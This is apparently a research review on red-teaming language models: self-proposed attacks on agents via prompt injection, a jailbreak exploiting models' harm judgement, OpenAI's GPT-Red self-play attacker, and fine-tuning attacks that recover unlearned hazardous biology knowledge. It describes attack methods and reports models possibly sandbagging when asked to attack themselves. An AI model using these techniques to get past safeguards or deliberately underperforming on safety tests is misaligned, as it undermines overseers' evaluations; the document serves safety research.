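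The targets were agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) working in simulated telecoms, office workflow, customer-management and coding systems. In direct misuse, the attacker is the user and gives the agent a malicious instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in something the agent reads during a harmless task. A judge program inspected the simulated system afterwards and counted an attack as successful only if the agent had done the harmful thing, which is a much stricter test than checking a reply for refusal phrases.

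| Critic | Proposer | Direct misuse | Indirect injection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target | Separate | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

Letting the target diagnose its own failures added 5.9 percentage points to the attack success rate. The gain was larger for indirect injection, where an attack can fail for reasons that aren't visible in the final reply, such as a tool error or a file the agent never opened. The success rate rose for all three agent systems under both kinds of attack.

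The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. No weighting of the three systems' individual rates produces both 73.1% and 76.0% for direct misuse, so the averages either include other results or contain an error. A simple average over the three systems would give gains of 5.5 points for direct misuse and 10.5 for indirect injection. The largest gain in any domain, from 44.4% to 66.7% for direct misuse in workflow tasks, may rest on very few cases, because those rates match four ninths and six ninths, and the rate with the target as proposer works out to two ninths. The paper's checklist still lists task counts, attack budgets and uncertainty estimates as details to add.

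To find out why the target was the better critic, Kang and colleagues deleted its reasoning from the context before asking for a diagnosis. On Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, success fell from 42% to 25% for direct misuse and from 31% to 17% for indirect injection. On GPT-5.1, it fell from 71% to 65% for direct misuse and from 82% to 67% for indirect injection.

Part of the target's advantage therefore comes from having access to the reasoning. This may not be self-knowledge in any deeper sense, because a separate session given the complete record, including the reasoning, might diagnose the failure equally well. Kang and colleagues' comparisons don't show whether it would. If it did, a tester would need only better logs and would gain nothing by asking the target.

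### Why a model's failure to attack itself proves little

When the target also wrote the next attack, overall success fell from 63.2% to 46.2%, although the same session had diagnosed the failure in both cases. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. Writing an attack on an AI agent resembles the harmful requests that safety training teaches a model to refuse. The three systems behaved very differently, however:

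| Agent system | Direct misuse, separate proposer | Direct misuse, target as proposer | Tasks with a refusal, target as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Google's agent kit | 43.5% | 38.1% | 71–80% in every set-up |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's agent kit | 85.5% | 60.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw | 86.2% | 56.7% | 84.0% |

With OpenClaw, an agent framework, refusals were close to zero when a separate session wrote the attacks, so the jump to 84.0% can explain most of the drop. Refusals can't explain the result with OpenAI's kit, where the same model almost never refused but still lost 25 points. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging, or performing worse than one could, but that they can't infer a motive from behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the separate attacker keeps a history of earlier attempts and their outcomes, while the target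 starts each attempt afresh and may see only the latest one.

In a safety test, the number of weaknesses the search missed matters more than why it missed them. With OpenClaw, the target failed to break itself on 43.3% of direct-misuse tasks, so it appeared to pass them. A separate proposer succeeded on 86.2% of tasks, 29.5 points more than the target did. If both searches used the same tasks, at least 68% of the apparent passes were false. With OpenAI's kit, at least 63% were.

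Further safety training could make this error worse. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse more firmly when asked to write attacks, and changes nothing else. The model will produce fewer successful attacks on itself and appear safer, but an outside attacker will find the same weaknesses as before. A gradient search doesn't have this problem, because refusals don't stop a tester from computing gradients. A tester who uses self-proposal should at least count refusals separately, because when the model refuses to write an attack, the program has nothing to test.

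The gap may also be shrinking. On a selected set of tasks with GPT-5.5, using the target as proposer lowered the success rate by 2.4 to 10.6 points, compared with 17.0 in the main study. In three of the four settings, the target working alone beat a separate critic and proposer. On direct attacks with OpenClaw, for example, it succeeded 62.3% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the separate critic and proposer. Using the target as critic with a separate proposer still did best in all four settings.

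### The Safety Paradox

An attacker can make use of a model's judgement even when the model diagnoses nothing. In *Safety Paradox* (June 2026), Hoang, Le and colleagues argued that a model's skill at recognising harmful content is itself a weakness. They wrote a single prompt intended to exploit this skill, without search or access to the model's internals, and tried it on 520 harmful requests. They separately measured how accurately each model could tell harmful requests from benign ones.

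Across 30 open models, the correlation between judgement accuracy and attack success was 0.80, and it was 0.83 on a second set of harmful requests. Llama 2 and some very small models judged poorly, and the attack almost never succeeded against them. Recent models in the Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 families often judged more than 85% of cases correctly, and the attack's success rate against them was usually above 80%.

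General capability could also explain this correlation. The 30 models span more than two years of rapid progress, and newer or larger models are better at nearly everything, including following complicated prompts. A weak model may resist only because it can't keep track of the prompt's instructions. The models also come from only a few families, so they provide fewer than 30 independent pieces of evidence.

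Hoang and colleagues support their reading with Bayes' rule. For a given harmful request, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a harmful reply. Let $J$ be the rate at which the model flags harmful replies as unsafe, divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. The probability $B$ that a reply is harmful, given that the model would flag it, is then

$$B=\frac{Jp}{Jp+1-p}$$

In terms of odds, this becomes

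$$\operatorname{logit}(B)=\operatorname{logit}(p)+\log J,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The paper treats $B$ as the attack's success rate. If $p$ is 2% and $J$ is 10, the odds of a harmful reply rise from 1 in 49 to 10 in 49, and $B$ is about 17%. Unless $p$ is exactly zero, $B$ approaches 100% as $J$ grows without limit, so a perfect judge would be the easiest model to break.

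The algebra is correct, but it describes filtering replies the model has already produced. If someone collected thousands of replies to a request and kept only the flagged ones, a share $B$ of those would be harmful. A new prompt makes the model produce different replies, and Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that these will match the filtered set.

To test the theory, Hoang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to change the judgement of four models. They rewarded one version of each model for classifying exchanges correctly and another at random, then measured judgement and attack success again. The last column below gives the value of $J$ that the formula would need to match the original model's results.

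| Model | Direct success, original | Judgement accuracy (degraded / original / improved) | Success under attack (degraded / original / improved) | $J$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.3% | 65.4 / 66.6 / 67.1% | 48.9 / 52.3 / 57.1% | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.2% | 63.3 / 66.5 / 67.0% | 81.5 / 82.8 / 84.6% | 396 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.0% | 70.6 / 74.3 / 81.5% | 18.1 / 19.6 / 31.2% | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9% | 71.0 / 79.4 / 81.9% | 24.4 / 81.1 / 90.3% | 144 |

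All eight changes in attack success go in the predicted direction, which makes this the best evidence for the paradox. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics moved by less than one point, so the training didn't damage the models broadly. But several of the changes are tiny. The 0.5-point improvement in judgement in both Qwen models is about three of the 596 test cases. The most dramatic result, Llama's fall from 81.1% to 24.4%, comes from a single model. Random rewards might also have made that model worse at handling this kind of prompt. Giving random rewards for an unrelated classification task would test this.

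The formula itself fits badly. With $p=0$, it gives $B=0$ whatever the value of $J$, yet the attack succeeded against Falcon on 19.6% of requests. No successes in 520 requests is consistent with a true $p$ of up to about 0.6%, but $J$ would still have to be at least 42 to produce that success rate.

The 144 for Llama is the ratio of the odds of success with the attack (4.29) to the odds without it (about 0.030). If the model flagged harmless replies as often as it missed harmful ones, an accuracy of 79.4% would mean a $J$ of about 3.9, and the formula would predict 10% success instead of 81.1%. Accuracy doesn't determine $J$, because a model that almost never raises a false alarm can have a very high $J$ while missing a lot of harm. Also, the accuracy test measured judgements of requests, while $J$ concerns replies. Hoang and colleagues simply expected accuracy and $J$ to rise together. That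 is hard to accept because Qwen2.5 needs the highest $J$ in the table but has the lowest accuracy.

Averaging over requests doesn't help the theory either. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and for any $J$ above 1 the formula is concave in $p$. By the same convexity argument that simplified UnlearnDiffAtk, the average of $B$ over requests is at most the formula's value at the average $p$, so this variation would push the required $J$ above 144.

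A simpler explanation is that the prompt raises $p$. One part of the prompt is meant to make the model more compliant in general. Hoang and colleagues tested that part alone, with nothing that called on the model's judgement, and it succeeded on 82.5% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.2% to the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. On four other models it succeeded on less than 1% of requests, while the rest of the prompt succeeded on more than 90% for three of those four. Judgement may well contribute on those models, but the formula treats $p$ as a fixed property of the model, and the attack evidently changes it.

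The effect of reasoning before answering varies between models. On OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with no reasoning and 0.2% with the most reasoning. Hoang and colleagues attribute this drop to training that teaches the model to recall its safety rules and apply them before it replies. Since reasoning gives a model more time to judge a request, the drop also suggests that better judgement doesn't always help the attacker. On Qwen 3.6 35B, however, turning reasoning on raised the success rate from 43.5% to 95.2%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rate stayed between 93.7% and 96.2% at every setting. Whether judgement protects a model seems to depend on whether training has taught the model to use it when deciding whether to refuse.

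This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, and it means a high score on a test of judgement is poor evidence that a model's refusals will hold. The training experiment gives some support to the claim that better judgement causes the vulnerability, but the mathematics gives much less.

### Reading the judgement from part of a model

A tester with white-box access can look for a model's judgement in its activations instead of asking for it. In *Targeting Alignment* (January 2025), Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues proposed that safety training builds a classifier into a language model, and that this classifier decides whether the model refuses. They tried to copy it by keeping only the model's first layers and training a small classifier on the activation at the last position of the prompt. The training labels recorded whether the full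 model had refused or complied, so the copy learned the model's actual decisions, including its mistakes.

The best copies needed as little as 20% of the layers to reach an F1 score above 80%. F1 combines the share of predicted refusals that were real with the share of real refusals that the copy predicted. In the five models tested, activations for safe and unsafe requests were furthest apart before the final layers. This makes sense if the earlier layers determine whether the model refuses and the later layers mainly generate the reply.

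A tester can also attack the partial model in place of the full one, by searching for an input that the partial model classifies as one the full model would answer, then trying that input on the full model. Attacks found on half of Llama 2 succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 22% for attacks found on the full model. Searching on half the model takes less compute. It also targets the refusal decision itself instead of a particular opening sentence, so the 22% partly reflected a poor search.

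The transfer also answers the objection that classifiers of this kind may detect information the model never uses, because inputs that fooled the copy usually changed what the full model did. However, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, whether or not it was harmful, so the 70% is better evidence about refusal than about harm. Akar's re-scoring of Subspace Rerouting showed that a success rate can fall far under a stricter judge.

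### Training a model to attack

If a safety-trained model tends to refuse to attack itself, a developer could train it to attack itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose giving a model a rule and rewarding it for writing an input that makes it break that rule. The reward is 0 if the model breaks the rule when given that input and −1 if it doesn't. This would directly counter the refusals that Kang and colleagues saw, but Pres and colleagues report no experiment.

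When the same model writes and receives the attacks, training can raise the score by making the model better at finding its weaknesses or by giving it more of them. Pres and colleagues suggest training the model to resist the attacks that succeed, which would counteract the incentive to add weaknesses. Using separate models to attack and defend avoids this problem.

OpenAI did this in July 2026 with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders train together. In each round, the program picks a task, a defender and a place where outside text could enter, such as an email the defender will read. It gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking private data. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, which the program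 inserts into the task. The defender then carries on with the task.

The attacker gets a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender gets one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. An attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering text that a real attacker couldn't reach, gets no reward. Reinforcement learning updates both sides, and as one improves, the other has a harder time.

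GPT-Red, the attacker, has grey-box access by the usual definitions, though Wallace and colleagues call it black-box. After a test, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and it often sees the probabilities of the defender's tokens. It doesn't use gradients or activations. OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and also used GPT-5.5 as one of the defenders, so in that pairing a retrained copy of the model attacked the original. This is close to self-proposal by a model whose reluctance has been trained out.

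In smaller controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from an internal "helpful-only" model instead. Defenders trained against an improving attacker ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could also test its drafts. Later versions of the attacker were generally better at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker's improvement wasn't specific to the latest defender.

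The choice of opponents also affected the attacks. Attackers trained against one defender often settled on a narrow style of attack. When the team trained an attacker against nine different models, its attacks on one didn't always work on the other eight. It had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses, which is what a tester wants from a search.

GPT-Red's training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, which is unusual for a single safety effort. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to be sold at the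 same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company reported six times fewer failures than GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Wallace and colleagues give more detailed results:

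| Test of GPT-5.6 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fresh attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Under 4% succeeded |
| Recorded human attacks from that competition | None succeeded |
| Attacks, datasets and a type of task kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| One hard category of direct prompt injection | The model resisted 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

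The result in the first row is impressive because GPT-Red could test its drafts on the model, and OpenAI had switched off the other protections that surround its products. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In image models, AdvUnlearn's low failure rates rose sharply once researchers tried a kind of search it hadn't trained against, and GPT-5.6's could rise in the same way. The human attacks are a weaker test because people wrote them against other models and nobody adapted them to this one.

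The third row is the most informative about new attacks, and its results are much worse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out all coding tasks and one dataset from each of the other task types. Failure rates on these tests ranged from 11% to nearly 50%. The tests were deliberately hard, so these rates don't estimate how often ordinary attacks succeed, but they show that robustness carried over only in part.

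It is also hard to say how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused. The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is between a model several versions older and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. The sixfold reduction is between neighbouring models, but the rest of their training also differs. The controlled experiments isolate the effect of self-play better, though they use a smaller model and a narrower set of tasks.

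GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that build up over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks, which try to get forbidden content out of a model. In its prompt-injection tasks, it could change only one tool response or a limited set of files. Its results therefore mostly concern whose instructions a model follows. A model can learn to ignore a hostile email without losing its knowledge of biology or explosives, and its own user may still find a way to ask for it. Wallace and colleagues describe gradient-based suffix searches as complementary to their approach, and none of their reported tests of GPT-5.6 uses one.

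## Whether changing a model's internals predicts attacks by prompt

GPT-Red reports only the prompts it finds, but a developer also has to worry about prompts nobody has thought of yet. One way to address this is to change the model's activations or weights, which is a harsher attack than any user could make, and measure how much of the suppressed ability returns. If little returns, prompts should recover little too. Che and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea in 2025.

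### The stress-test argument

Che and colleagues want language models to have a wide safety margin, as buildings do, because developers can't foresee every attack. Tampering with a model's internals is a realistic threat when its weights are public, so the test measures that danger directly. Users of a closed model can only send it prompts, so there the test is useful only as evidence about attacks by prompt.

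The argument has a sound core. Let $P^*$ be the most hazardous knowledge that any prompt could draw out of a model, and $T^*$ the most that anyone could draw out by changing the internals as well. Someone who can change the internals can also type prompts, so $P^*\le T^*$. But a tester never sees either quantity. A search finds only some of the attacks that exist, so the best results found, $\hat P$ and $\hat T$, satisfy

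$$\hat P\le P^*\le T^*,\qquad \hat T\le T^*$$

These inequalities don't show whether $\hat T$ is above $P^*$, which is what the tester wants to know. Measuring $T^*$ itself wouldn't help, because anyone can teach almost any model biology with enough training. The tester has to limit the tampering to make the result informative, but a limited attack no longer covers everything a prompt can do.

The comparison with buildings is weaker here. A floor that holds five tonnes will hold one because the two loads differ only in size. A short bout of fine-tuning and a clever prompt differ in kind, so only experiments can show whether the fine-tuning usually recovers more than the prompt.

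### One base model, eight ways to forget

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each, evenly spaced through training. With one public model added, they had 65 models. They tested the models for hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions, each with four options, used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons.

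Two of the five prompt attacks were gradient searches, GCG and its predecessor AutoPrompt. The others were a search guided by the probability the model assigns to the text, a loop in which a second language model revises the prompt, and a prompt written by hand. The six tampering attacks altered the embeddings, altered the activations at an early layer, pruned some weights, or fine-tuned the model in one of three ways. One kind of fine-tuning was "benign" and used ordinary Wikipedia articles. The other two used biology papers, one adjusting all the weights and the other training a small add-on to them (LoRA).

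Every attack had to be universal, meaning that one prompt or one change to the model had to work for all the questions. This prevented an attack from succeeding by supplying the answer to a particular question.

The table gives accuracy on the biology questions for the best version from each method. Guessing would score 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
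|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

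The unlearning score measures how far a method lowers biology accuracy without damaging the model's general ability. It is the drop in biology accuracy minus the drop in the average of three general tests, divided by the largest useful drop in biology accuracy (from 70% to 25%). Representation rerouting scores $(0.44-0.01)/0.45=0.96$. TAR lowered biology accuracy almost as much, but it also lowered the general average by 38 points, so it scores $(0.42-0.38)/0.45=0.09$.

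Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, trains a model so that its activations on hazardous biology become perpendicular to what they were before. It lowered accuracy by 44 points. The best prompt attack restored about 5% of that loss, and the best tampering attack restored 91%.

TAR is the only method in the table that resisted tampering. It trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks for this purpose. But the TAR model often struggled to write fluent text, so its low score under attack may partly reflect a general lack of ability.

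In the first row, a prompt raised the original model's accuracy by five points, even though nobody had hidden any knowledge in that model. Some attacks must therefore make a model better at multiple-choice tests, so some of the accuracy a model regains under attack may not come from recovered knowledge.

### Exceeding prompt attacks and tracking them

The case for treating fine-tuning as a conservative estimate rests on its record against prompts: 64 of 65 models against the best prompt attack, and 60 against the UK AI Security Institute's hidden one. (One line of the paper says that fine-tuning attacks overestimate a model's "robustness", but the results show that they overestimate its vulnerability.)

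The 65 models are far from independent, because eight versions saved from one training run have a lot in common. If each method counts as one trial, there are only about eight. Even a perfect record over eight independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 31%.

A tester could also produce a high estimate without running any attacks, by assuming that unlearning had done nothing and putting every model at 70%. No prompt attack in the table got any unlearned model above 39%, so this guess would have been conservative for all eight methods. Fine-tuning improves on the guess only if it gives a low figure when the knowledge is gone. Among these models, it gave a low figure only for TAR, which was badly damaged.

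Predicting which models are more vulnerable to prompts is a different virtue. Suppose three models gain the following points of accuracy under attack (the numbers are invented):

| | Best prompt attack | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| Second model | 6 | 3 | 34 |
| Third model | 10 | 5 | 40 |

Test A always gives half the prompt attack's figure, so the correlation between them is 1. Test B always gives a higher figure than the prompt attack, but the correlation is zero. A developer choosing the safest of the three models would want Test A, while a regulator who needs a cautious figure for one model would want Test B.

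In Che and colleagues' results, the success of altering embeddings or activations, pruning, and benign fine-tuning all correlated with the success of prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers exceeded prompt attacks most reliably but was much less consistent at ranking models. The table also shows that tampering can exceed prompt attacks without producing the same ranking. Tampering recovered less from RMU (57%) than from representation rerouting (66%), but prompts recovered more from RMU (34% against 28%).

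The correlations were weaker for the hidden attack, and only pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated clearly with it. Both disturb the model without targeting biology. Perhaps they measure how fragile the suppression is, and fragile suppression also fails under a range of prompts.

Che and colleagues also used principal component analysis to look for common patterns. This method finds a few underlying scores that can roughly reconstruct all eleven attack results for a model. Three scores accounted for 89% of the variation. They take this to mean that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. That may be right, but the five prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so their results were already largely redundant. The score that accounted for the most variation mainly separated fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks, which fits the split between exceeding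 and tracking.

Che and colleagues tested whether a tester who already has prompt attacks learns anything more from tampering. They used the results of a few attacks to predict the worst that any prompt attack would do, leaving out one unlearning method and one prompt attack at a time so that each prediction concerned something new. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when tampering attacks were also available. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 59% to 69%.

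Part of this gain may come from how they chose the predictors. They report the best combination of attacks in each case, and the larger pool contains every combination from the smaller one, so its best result could hardly be lower. Adding six tampering attacks to the five prompt attacks also raises the number of possible four-attack combinations from 5 to 330, so some will do well by luck.

The measured gain may also understate how much tampering can help. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlated at 0.88, so when one was left out, the other could stand in for it. A new attack might resemble neither, and tampering could then add more. Tampering didn't consistently help predict the average success of prompt attacks, as opposed to the worst case.

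### Where the estimate fell short

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on refusals, using nine ready-made versions of the same Llama model. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with everything. The better fine-tuning attack again beat the best of the five prompt attacks on every model except the compliant one, which had few refusals left to remove. Nine models were too few to show whether those more vulnerable to one kind of attack were also more vulnerable to the other.

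Then they tried Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that works through a conversation of several turns. Tampering results correlated well with Cascade's but did not tend to exceed them. This exception is more serious than the five models on which the hidden biology attack beat tampering, because real attackers hold conversations. The comparison is a little unfair to tampering, since the tampered models got only one turn. A tester could fine-tune a model and also hold a conversation with it, but that would be a different and more expensive test.

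The estimate also doesn't carry over well between tasks. The 65 models' WMDP scores correlated at 0.64 with their scores on the UK AI Security Institute's own test of dangerous biology skills. Once Che and colleagues allowed for that correlation, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP predicted little about results on the institute's test, though pruning and benign fine-tuning were exceptions.

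Some later papers nevertheless describe the result as an upper bound. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) cites Che and colleagues for "upper-bound estimates". *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) says that fine-tuning attacks bound the success of other attacks because changing the weights gives the most flexibility. The bound holds for $T^*$, the worst that tampering could do, but not for the attacks that anyone has run, as Cascade and the one exception among the 65 models show.

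All of these models also descend from one fairly small base model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, with nine tampering attacks run on 21 open models and tuned to each one. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth, so that broken models would not be mistaken for dangerous ones. A judge rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how willing and useful they were. For every model, at least one attack raised this rating above 0.74.

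In preliminary runs, larger models resisted tampering no better than smaller ones. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, versus 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, versus 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. So the small Llama model isn't the only one whose refusals are easy to undo. But *TamperBench* measures only tampering, so it doesn't test whether tampering with these other models is more effective than prompt attacks or predicts them.

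*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence of a link. In the few examples it tested, prompts that were more effective on their own also produced more effective fine-tuning attacks.

### Teaching or recovering

Fine-tuning is the most conservative of these tests, but also the most likely to add the ability it is meant to reveal. If a tester trains a model on biology papers and the model then answers biology questions, it could have learned the answers from the papers.

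The main text of Che and colleagues' paper limits the fine-tuning attacks to 16 training steps and 128 examples. Its appendix lists four runs with 400 examples and 25 to 50 steps, so some attacks could have taught the model more than the main text suggests. The best evidence that the attacks didn't teach the models hazardous knowledge comes from the smallest attack, a single training step on 64 papers about non-hazardous biology, which can't teach a model much about dangerous viruses. That step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

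Earlier work supports the same conclusion. Feng and colleagues report that an unlearned model's score on the hazardous questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after fine-tuning on just five harmless examples, close to the original model's 64.4%. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, removing certain directions from the activations raised accuracy to 64.7% without any training, so this method is even less likely to have taught the model the answers.

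Feng and colleagues nonetheless show that fine-tuning can raise a model's scores on facts it was never trained on. They used questions about invented authors and a model, Phi-1.5, that came out before the questions were written. Training the model on questions about some of the authors significantly improved its scores on questions about the others. It had no facts about those other authors to recall, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

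They raise the same worry about optimised prompts. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. WMDP's biology test has just under 1,300 questions, and stating the answers to 55% of them takes about 1,430 bits, so a prompt that achieves 55% accuracy could in principle contain all the answers needed. But the search that produced the 55% figure used fewer than ten questions, so it could have got the answers to the rest only from the model.

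The format of the questions is a more damaging problem. On one unlearned model, an optimised prompt produced 53.9% accuracy when Feng and colleagues checked which answer letter the model preferred, but only 26.3% when they had it write out an answer. Fine-tuning produced a similar gap for one of two unlearning methods. A model can also beat chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so an attack that raises a model's score from 26% to 46% may have restored only a habit of choosing long answers. The 66% for representation rerouting therefore doesn't mean that a user could get the model to write out two thirds of the hazardous answers.

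Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two explanations better. Their standard for removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the answer, the weights should look the same whichever answer had been true. In the language of information theory, with $\theta$ for the original weights, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning and $Y$ for the true answer, the mutual information must be zero:

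$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so researchers approximate it. They collect facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrain it on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Since the training facts don't reveal the test facts, any accuracy above guessing should come from knowledge that stayed in the model after unlearning. As a check, they ran the same retraining with invented birthdays on a model that had never seen them, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy, not far above guessing.

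They measured success by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, this ratio was at least 88% for every method they tried, as long as the unlearning hadn't done much damage elsewhere. The ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered, because correct guesses count towards it. If the original model scored 70%, a model with no knowledge left would still score 25% by guessing, which gives a ratio of $25/70$, or 36%. A ratio of 88% would then mean that the unlearned model had recovered about 81% of the original model's accuracy above guessing.

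When Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods worked well, with ratios below 35%. Facts learned in late fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts learned in the original training, so researchers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts may overestimate their methods.

A low ratio doesn't prove the facts were removed, either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't be used on skills such as programming.

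### Models that never learned

The best control is a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to dangerous biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computation and didn't noticeably harm other abilities. They also applied circuit breaking to a model trained on the ordinary data, so they could compare suppressing the knowledge with never learning it.

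They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on the same Wikipedia articles. The circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions didn't change. The articles therefore can't have supplied the knowledge, which must have survived in the weights of the circuit-broken models. This doesn't prove that the same is true of Che and colleagues' Llama models, but representation rerouting is the same method as circuit breaking, so recovery of existing knowledge is by far the likelier explanation of what happened to it.

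The filtered models also strongly resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. A fine-tuning test can therefore give a low figure on a model that otherwise works properly, which Che and colleagues' 65 models couldn't show. A short fine-tuning attack would separate the filtered models from the suppressed ones, and how well a test separates them (its discrimination) determines how much confidence a clean result justifies.

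Attacks on activations were a less reliable test. On multiple-choice questions, they were surprisingly effective against the filtered models, which had little hazardous knowledge to recover. The same attacks failed when O'Brien and colleagues scored the text of each answer without showing the model the choices. They suspect that the attacks taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions would have wrongly concluded that the filtered models had much hazardous knowledge.

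Ignorance has limits as a safeguard, however. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences held when they both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage. A model that passes every tampering test may therefore still help a user who supplies the dangerous text or connects the model to a search engine. Also, 10,000 fine-tuning steps are not many for an attacker who can already run a hundred. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data, since WMDP and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

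Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. In other researchers' models, filtering out toxic text didn't reliably make refusals harder to undo, perhaps because being rude or complying with a request doesn't require rare facts.

### Defences against the test itself

Most developers can't retrain a large model from scratch, so researchers keep looking for unlearning that survives fine-tuning. Results up to early 2026 were poor. Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences on three base models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. A released version of TAR had a worst score under attack 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its accuracy on a general test fell from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Che and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about TAR.

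Newer methods look better, at least in their developers' own tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) starts from a standard unlearning method and adds training meant to make relearning harder. After an attacker fine-tuned on 60 examples, accuracy on hazardous biology was 63% with the standard method alone and 36% with the added training.

A model might resist fine-tuning because it has become bad at learning anything, just as an image model damaged by erasure might fail to learn a new word. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) checks for this by also training its models on a harmless new task, sorting news articles by topic. Its method reduced the recovery of hazardous knowledge and improved learning on the new task, so the models' resistance doesn't come from a general inability to learn.

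Comparing methods by how much accuracy fine-tuning restores can also mislead when the models start at different accuracies. If fine-tuning takes one model from 30% to 50% and another from 45% to 55%, the second gains less but ends up more accurate. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models that start at nearly the same accuracy, using Deeb and Roger's retraining test. Its method still left less for the attacker to recover.

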